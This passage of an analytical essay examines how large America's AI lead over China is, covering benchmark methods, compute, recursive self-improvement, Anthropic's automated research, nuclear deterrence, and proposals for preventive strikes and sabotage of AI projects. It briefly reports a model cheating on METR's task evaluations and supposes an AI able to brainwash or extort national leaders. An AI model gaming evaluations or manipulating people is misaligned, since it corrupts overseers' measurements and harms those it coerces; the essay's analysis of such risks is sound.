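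A lag also describes only past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4 months is the time since an American company reached GLM-5.2's level, and it can't be used to predict how long a Chinese company will need to reach 60. UK AISI gave a similar warning about hacking, because two American models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

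### Which tests, and who runs them

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Both sets of results could be accurate, because they come from different tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics competitions, where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

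CAISI combined these results with a method that examiners use for students. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then drew a trend line through each country's best models and measured the time between the lines.

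The margin of 28 points covers statistical error but not the choice of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. More weight on mathematics would probably have shortened the lag, and more weight on hacking would have lengthened it. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard. CAISI is not neutral, since it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, but DeepSeek was not neutral about its own model either.

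Other evidence also suggests that public tests make the gap look too small. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Doubling Epoch's four months would give CAISI's eight, though the match may be a coincidence.

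The post also describes an error that can make Chinese models look worse than they are. People who want to keep their test questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose systems may be badly configured. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

People had much the same argument over Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), El Financiero's Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, concluded that K3 had practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee seller, but most of the sites worked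 perfectly, so the test could not show which of those models was best.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives 32.2 percent for K3 and reports that it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which American models did in 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 may well have been nearly level with the leading models at building websites and far behind them at breaking into browsers. A single lag for "Chinese AI" averages over such differences,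 and a government worried about cyberattacks needs the browser result much more than the website result.

A model's score on a given test can depend on the software that supports it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. Comparing the second score with a Chinese model's score on the standard software would make the American lead look 37 points larger because of the software alone.

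METR, an American research group, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. If these lengths double every four months, which is roughly the recent pace, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take about a year and a half. The choice of scoring rule could therefore change the model's estimated position by more than twice the average gap between the two countries.

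In the missile debate, the formula for estimating silo losses magnified moderate errors in the assumed CEP. Lowering it from 370 to 220 meters raised the estimated share of silos destroyed from 59 to 89 percent. Estimates of the AI lead are fragile mainly because the lead is short, so ordinary disagreements about testing change the estimate by as much as the lead itself. A change in method that affects both countries' models equally should leave the estimated lead about the same, but testing American models one way and Chinese models another could distort it.

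### Computing power and price

The American lead looks much larger when measured in computing power. IFP estimates a sixteenfold advantage, which according to ChinaTalk already includes the computing power that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that plentiful electricity cannot make up for it. If so, electricity capacity is a poor measure of who is ahead.

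More computing power does not always produce a better model, however. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Yet K2.5, released six and a half months later, scored slightly higher. Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot used only a small fraction of xAI's computing power. Better methods and distillation probably both helped.

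Chinese models lead on price. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far. CAISI found a smaller difference when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. A country with slightly worse but much cheaper models may use more AI than its rival, and test scores don't measure how much AI a country uses.

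### Estimates that proved wrong

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people concluded that China had caught up. 80,000 Hours calls them half right. R1 scored about three points below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch AI's index, and o1 had come out only the month before, so China was close but still behind. The gap grew again when OpenAI released o3 in April, and at the end of 2025 Epoch still knew of no Chinese model that had passed it. In January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3.

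R1 also surprised people who thought China was far behind. Chinese companies had needed 14 months to pass GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and R1 followed only four months later. It did not fully match them, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

Evaluators can also misjudge how fast the leaders are moving. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A Chinese model one doubling behind would lag by eight months at the first rate and by less than five at the second.

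### What outsiders cannot see

Testers can download and examine a Chinese open model, which American analysts could never do with a Soviet guidance system. They know less about the best American models, because the companies often use them internally for months before selling them. Epoch can score only models with enough public results. To account for this delay, ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months, and cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out. The two months are the author's own estimate, which only the companies have the information to check.

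Unreleased Chinese models could also make the lead look longer than it is, because outside estimates assume that the Chinese government has nothing much better than what Chinese companies release. Qian finds that many Americans worry about a secret Chinese advantage, and tests of public models can't rule one out. A secret project to train a leading model would still need many advanced chips, so chip sales, smuggling cases and data center construction are better evidence of whether one exists than test scores are. But outsiders can only estimate how many chips have reached China illegally and how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad under other names.

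Chinese officials can find out how good their own laboratories' unreleased models are, but they have to guess what OpenAI and Anthropic are using internally. They could easily overestimate or underestimate the American lead, and American officials would have no reliable way of knowing which.

A change in the lead caused by theft would be the hardest to detect. A Chinese laboratory that stole the files of an unreleased American model could go from several months behind to roughly level in a day. Published estimates would still show a lag until the laboratory released something based on what it had taken.

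## Would an AI lead give an advantage that could be used?

Most estimates put the American lead over China in AI at four to nine months, which is less time than the United States usually needs to build a new weapon. People who still expect such a lead to decide the contest give two reasons. The first is that AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead might grow into a large one. The second is that whoever has a large lead might be able to destroy, disable or intercept a rival's nuclear weapons, which are the rival's best protection against coercion. That would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals.

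### When progress feeds on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. This depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, the training time to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

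Better methods affect the search for further methods in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Economists describe such links by elasticities: the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Call the direct effect d, the effect of AI capability on research r, and the effect of efficiency on capability c. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

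d + r × c > 1

Suppose d is 0.4, r is 0.5 and c is 0.8, so d + rc is 0.8. A 1 percent rise in efficiency then leads to 0.8 percent more new improvements a year. Since improvements rise by a smaller percentage than efficiency, efficiency's percentage growth slows. If r rises to 1, the sum is 1.2 and growth speeds up.

To estimate the real figures, Cunningham and colleagues note that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the two have doubled together. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

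The best Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a figure that is very probably too high. Over 16 points, it amounts to a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

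This conclusion could easily be wrong. The 9 percent is an average, and if the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be 19 percent, well above the threshold. The paper also lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. In the same calculation, figures below threefold would raise the threshold, while the tenfold figure would lower it to about 7 percent, below even the 9 percent average. By contrast, OpenAI says the share of its research computing power that goes to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold should be higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

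### What could slow the loop

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI systems making up nearly all of it. The prediction has some support, since Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any given time in August 2026.

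Adding workers does not increase results proportionally if they all have to wait for something else, such as computing power or human input. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments in 2024, and a larger workforce would have to share the same chips. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

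AI also helps with some parts of research much more than others. If training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI eliminates almost all the computing needed for one of them, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples first. Such progress could come in a spurt that looks like the start of an explosion and then fades.

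### The evidence from Anthropic

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or closely collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot check.

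The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR then examined Anthropic's data, unreleased models and staff interviews between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. That would mean AI had made research about 1.7 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's judgment in August.

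METR had much better access than outsiders normally get, but readers have to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives a reason to discount such answers: METR's earlier research found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. METR also points out that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, so it is not very reassuring that Claude does nothing entirely alone.

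The pace of progress can double once and then stay at the new level. The lead over China depends more on whether, and how soon, Chinese laboratories get the same boost.

### How a six-month lead grows or fades

In a made-up example, two countries have each been gaining 15 index points a year, and one is six months ahead, or 7.5 points. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 30 points a year, while the follower's own research continues to add 15.

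In the first case, the follower copies nothing. In the second, it closes a quarter of the remaining gap each month by training on the leader's outputs, stealing the leader's methods and using its published work.

| | At the start | After a year without copying | After a year with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 7.5 | 22.5 | 5.1 |
| Time since the leader was at the follower's level | 6 months | 9 months | 2 months |

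Without copying, the gap triples, and the follower needs 18 months at its own pace to cover it. With copying, the leader still does research twice as fast but loses most of its lead. The gap in points stays the same if the follower makes up a sixth of it each month by copying. If the follower's own AI gives it the same boost six months after the leader's, the lead stays at six months, but the gap doubles to 15 points because six months then represents twice as much progress.

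Nobody has measured the monthly rate of copying, and the leader can influence it. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals less to learn from, but it also gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. Open models have not caught up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed model's lead over the best open one at 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024, on a leaderboard based on people's votes. The scores were still close, with Anthropic at 1,503 and Alibaba at 1,449. By the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time.

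A country that stole the leader's model would still need chips to run it. With a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, and so would have far fewer automated researchers. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so stolen methods may be less useful to a country that cannot carry out such runs.

The size of an AI lead matters more than who crosses a particular threshold first. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no threshold of superintelligence would automatically bring supremacy to a country that crossed it a week early. If Chinese systems remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its independence.

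Even if an AI lead grew quickly, it might grow mostly in abilities that are not enough for military tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI research relies most on these abilities, but finding a submarine or running a weapons factory also requires others.

### What nuclear weapons still protect

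In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a very large AI lead would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade and has failed to make North Korea give up its weapons.

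Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as it normally will when its own survival is at stake.

To escape the auction, a country would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to do this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles.

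**Submarines** are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so a search has to rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and send underwater drones to investigate them. A defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noises from decoys. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that submarines could also move to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy could not hunt them.

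The attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same moment. If there were ten, and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only 60 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one survived. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI has a better prospect of finding mobile missiles, because the task is to recognize vehicles in more satellite images than human analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can collect pictures for training a model. According to Winter-Levy, AI might reduce the area an attacker has to search, and then bomb, by orders of magnitude. But the countermeasures are cheap, and most do not require advanced AI. Crews can hide launchers under nets and in tunnels, drive them faster, move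 them at night and build convincing dummies.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider a cyberattack on command networks perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach. Fearon replies that a country can separate its nuclear systems from other networks more strictly and protect its messages with printed tables of random codes. Separation can fail, since the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges whose controls were not connected to the internet. Fearon's stronger argument is that cutting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the connection came back.

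A missile defense has to deal with whatever the enemy fires, and the enemy needs only a few warheads to get through. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 percent of 400 warheads, and the defense has a 90 percent chance of intercepting each of the other 20. It would have only about a 12 percent chance of stopping them all. The enemy could also use missiles that change course in flight, add decoys or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon adds that countries might smuggle small nuclear bombs into a rival's territory in advance. These measures might preserve deterrence, but he acknowledges that they would make the world more dangerous.

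No country could rehearse an AI-enabled disarming strike against the real target, and the same was true of a strike on the Minuteman silos. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an official who said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who believed this would still have to risk his own country's cities on a plan with thousands of steps that nobody had tried.

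### One force at a time, or all at once

The Scowcroft Commission objected to judging American missile silos in isolation from the bombers and submarines. The same objection applies to many claims about AI. The claim that AI would end deterrence by exposing submarines, for example, considers only one part of a country's nuclear forces, as did the claim that destroying the Minuteman missiles would end it. Even if AI made submarines easy to find, a country with missiles in silos, mobile launchers and bombers on alert could still retaliate, and attacking those forces would require different weapons and intelligence.

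The Commission's reasoning relied on a physical limit on Soviet missiles, which could not both catch the bombers on the ground and hit the silos without warning. Attacks that use AI might not face such a limit. The same improvement in analyzing sensor data could help find both submarines and mobile launchers, and one successful attack on the command network could cut off every force from its commanders at once. Missile defense would then have to stop only the weapons that could still be launched.

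If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of disabling each of three forces and the chances are independent, it has a 51 percent chance of disabling all three. If a single breakthrough determines success against all three, that chance could be as high as 80 percent. A government that wants to preserve its deterrent therefore needs forces that do not depend on the same network or the same kind of concealment.

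The common weakness might also be a country's leaders. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or extort them, and admits he is not sure what anyone could do about it. He objects that if people may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, they can invent endless threats and no policy will be adequate. Excluding such abilities is sensible for planning, but his objection does not show that they are impossible, and his conclusion depends partly on excluding them.

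### If progress outruns adaptation

Nearly all the countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, "windows of vulnerability" could open even though each problem has a solution.

He thinks some of these windows would be hard for the threatened country to see. Covering the ocean floor with sensors or building a large missile defense takes years and leaves visible traces, but a better way of analyzing existing satellite images might leave none. The threatened country would not know that its launchers had become easier to find, so it would have no particular reason to move them.

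This is the best argument that a short lead could matter, because the attacker would need only software and existing sensors. The attacker would still have to test the system, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to trust the results. Winter-Levy expects governments to do this much more slowly than AI develops, which would limit how much an attacker gains from fast progress. Governments worried about such a window can also act before they detect one, since decoys and stricter separation of command networks are useful whether or not a rival has made a breakthrough.

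Delaney also thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Against more speculative methods, such as tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, he expects that dozens of warheads might survive. He still takes decisive strategic advantage seriously because he thinks a country could build one over time, first through its economy and industry and later through new weapons.

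### Advantage without a disarming strike

A country can gain from an AI lead without defeating its rival's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons protected it from invasion but could not fix its economy or hold its republics together, and it collapsed with its arsenal intact. If AI made one country's economy grow several times faster than its rival's for a decade, that country could win allies, set the terms of trade and outspend its rival on every kind of weapon without threatening the rival's survival.

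Cyber operations could help in a smaller war. Fearon concedes that a country able to close the holes in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly. Better targeting might also help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would on balance favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Even so, a temporary advantage could be enough to seize an island or a border province, and the victim might not think getting it back was worth a nuclear war.

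AI-run influence campaigns could weaken a country from within by spreading distrust. Fearon takes this danger seriously but does not think it would come mainly from the leading power. Small groups could run such campaigns too, and existing technology makes them possible.

The advantage from a lead in these cases depends on how quickly a country can turn ideas into things people use. Fearon suspects the greatest military benefit may go to the country that makes its defense industry most efficient, which is largely a political problem. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

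### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of the race what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI can be built, have more clues about how to build it, and have every reason to hurry.

If the United States had a lead, it could use its AI to hack Chinese AI programs, or ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes, although China has a veto in the Security Council. It could share the technology and give up its lead. Or it could do nothing and enjoy an economic boom, but a single year of 10 percent growth would leave the American economy only about 7 percent larger than a year of 3 percent growth. Gwern does not accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, since the AGIs may only suggest an option that the government has already refused.

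The United States faced a similar question during its nuclear monopoly. The monopoly lasted four years, far longer than any current estimate of the US lead in AI. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. Gwern calls this plan viable but says it was never going to happen. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or from building its own bomb.

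Supporters of the race can reply that the Soviet Union caught up because nuclear weapons, unlike AI, cannot help design better versions of themselves. If an AI lead compounds, as in the example without copying, the follower never catches up, so the leader does not need to plan for that. But this argument depends on a feedback loop that nobody has shown to be strong enough, and on laboratories keeping secrets, which they have found hard to do. Hacking Chinese laboratories to protect the lead would mean attacking a nuclear power over something it might regard as vital.

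Amodei's proposal to use the lead for safety research avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require the United States to dominate China. The extra months would be worthwhile if they made the systems safer, even if China then caught up.

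## Could belief in an AI window lead to attack or haste?

A government can act on the belief that an AI lead would be decisive even if the belief is wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a researcher at RAND, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. Leaders might attack because they fear that a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, even if no AI could make that possible.

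A government that believes in an AI window could bomb its rival's data centers, sabotage the rival's AI projects without starting an open war, or hurry its own projects and test them less. An attack is the most dangerous of these choices and probably the least likely, while haste can happen without a decision by any head of government.

### Attacking before a rival has AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They asked how its approach would affect international politics if progress continued, and did not try to predict whether anyone would build it. The study also appeared under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

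The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework. The table pairs each variable with a belief that would push leaders toward an attack.

| Variable | Belief that makes an attack more likely |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good |
| How well an attack would work | A strike would stop the rival's project or delay it for years |
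| What an attack would cost | The rival could not retaliate severely |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | The rival will fight or dominate us anyway |

Burdette and Demelash found the odds of attack highest when leaders hold the beliefs in the top row. These beliefs matter because they change how much risk a government will accept. Suppose leaders think that domination by a rival's AI would be as bad as a nuclear war, and that a strike would halve the chance of domination. If they put that chance at 20 percent, the strike removes 10 percentage points, so they might accept up to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If they put it at 2 percent, they should accept no more than a 1 percent risk, even though the rival's data centers could be identical in both cases.

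The study considers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. However, an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI appears more likely than an attack to prevent one, even though the country that is falling behind seems to have more to fear. A government that already had AGI would know that it worked, while a government trying to stop a rival would have to start a war based on a forecast. The leading country might also expect to suffer fewer losses in an attack because of its AI.

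But the monopoly might be brief. If the United States reached AGI with its present lead of four to nine months, a president would have to recognize the advantage, approve a plan and attack a nuclear power before the lead ran out.

The closest precedents are attacks, planned or carried out, on nuclear programs. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China held its first test in October 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the raid led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined weapons program. Unlike Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, China could respond to a strike on its data centers with hundreds of them.

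According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Leaders would probably want to be fairly sure of the danger before bombing another nuclear power, but they would need much less certainty to approve a cyberattack or a bigger research budget.

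RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI. They focused on finding out what was happening in both countries and on how the government should work with AI companies. Their response is mildly reassuring, although players in an exercise have nothing to lose by waiting.

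Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling officials how powerful AGI might become lets them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, because somebody else would eventually tell them. Advisers should also explain the obstacles to winning a war with AGI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies respond to each other's advances, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win. AGI would also face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victories between great powers rare. Officials who accept this have less reason to attack or rush.

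### The proposal to plan for strikes

In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, said the United States should prepare for such an attack. Stokes, who works on Indo-Pacific security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed the idea in a report, *Superpowers and AGI*, and at an online event. According to a South China Morning Post article quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he wanted agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

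Stokes was considering a situation in which the United States leads by some months, but a surprise breakthrough might bring China to AGI first, perhaps with the help of its progress in robotics. He argued that the US government should then consider extreme actions, from state-backed espionage to strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes might come before the system was finished. He reportedly acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The title of OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry, leaves out these conditions. The entry reports that many critics called the idea reckless.

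Planning for an emergency is different from recommending an attack, and it is sensible to decide before a crisis what evidence would be good enough. But if a breakthrough surprised American intelligence agencies, they would also understand it poorly. Analysts watched Soviet missile tests for years and still had to revise their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy in 1985. They would have much less time to judge an unexpected AI system.

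An attack on a Chinese AI project would do the most damage before training ended, when the evidence that the system was dangerous would be weakest. A trained model is a set of files that its owners can copy to other sites, so bombing the data center where they trained it would not remove it. Strikes could still reduce the number of chips China had to run the copies.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

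In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wanted to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning has five steps.

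1. A state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, most likely by letting AI systems take over AI research.
2. If the state keeps control of the result, it may be able to dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the rivals may suffer along with everyone else.
3. The rivals are in danger either way, so they will not wait to see which happens.
4. They can disable the project fairly easily, because it depends on large data centers, a steady supply of power and employees whom spies can watch or recruit.
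5. Every state can foresee this, so none makes the bid.

The sabotage would begin with spying and covert action, such as hackers or insiders damaging a training run. If that failed, a rival could openly attack power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues believed the leading AI powers were already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear, improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, build data centers far from cities, and make it possible to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

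MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, whereas under MAIM it attacks first, based on its judgment of what its rival's computers are doing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

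It is also hard to say what should trigger sabotage. The obvious red line is AI systems doing AI research without people, but companies seem likely to reach it gradually. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led had reached 26 percent by August 2026. A rival that waits for 100 percent may act too late, but ordinary commercial work will cross a much lower threshold.

Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, and doubts that American security can prevent this. But he adds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might see evidence of an American bid for it and not believe it.

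Even good intelligence would produce false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of the large projects a country watches are real attempts to build superintelligence, and its analysts correctly identify 90 percent of each kind of project. In 1,000 assessments, they would catch 45 of the 50 real attempts and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950 projects. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and each false alarm might lead the country to attack a project that posed no threat.

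Dispersing computing power protects an AI project from sabotage less well than dispersal protects a nuclear deterrent, though some critics worry that a state could escape sabotage this way. Suppose a project uses ten equal data centers, and a saboteur has an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is only 11 percent. One surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack, but the AI project would keep only two data centers on average, and with two its training would take about five times as long.

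Even successful sabotage would only delay the project, which would still have its researchers, its methods, and probably copies of its earlier models. The saboteur would have to attack again whenever the project recovered, risking retaliation each time.

Covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but it may be a poor deterrent. Engineers may blame a failed training run on a software fault, so their government may not realize it has been warned. Mueller sees the same difficulty for the defender, who cannot credibly threaten to punish an attack without knowing who carried it out. A missile strike would make both the attack and the attacker obvious, but it would mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

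Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by asking governments to agree on an escalation ladder in advance and make their projects easier to inspect. These measures would reduce the risk of mistakes, and putting data centers in remote places would reduce deaths if deterrence failed. But governments that could agree on red lines and admit inspectors would already have much of an arms control treaty, and might have less need to threaten sabotage.

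### Racing and cutting corners

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that unrestrained competition is already making AI less safe. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

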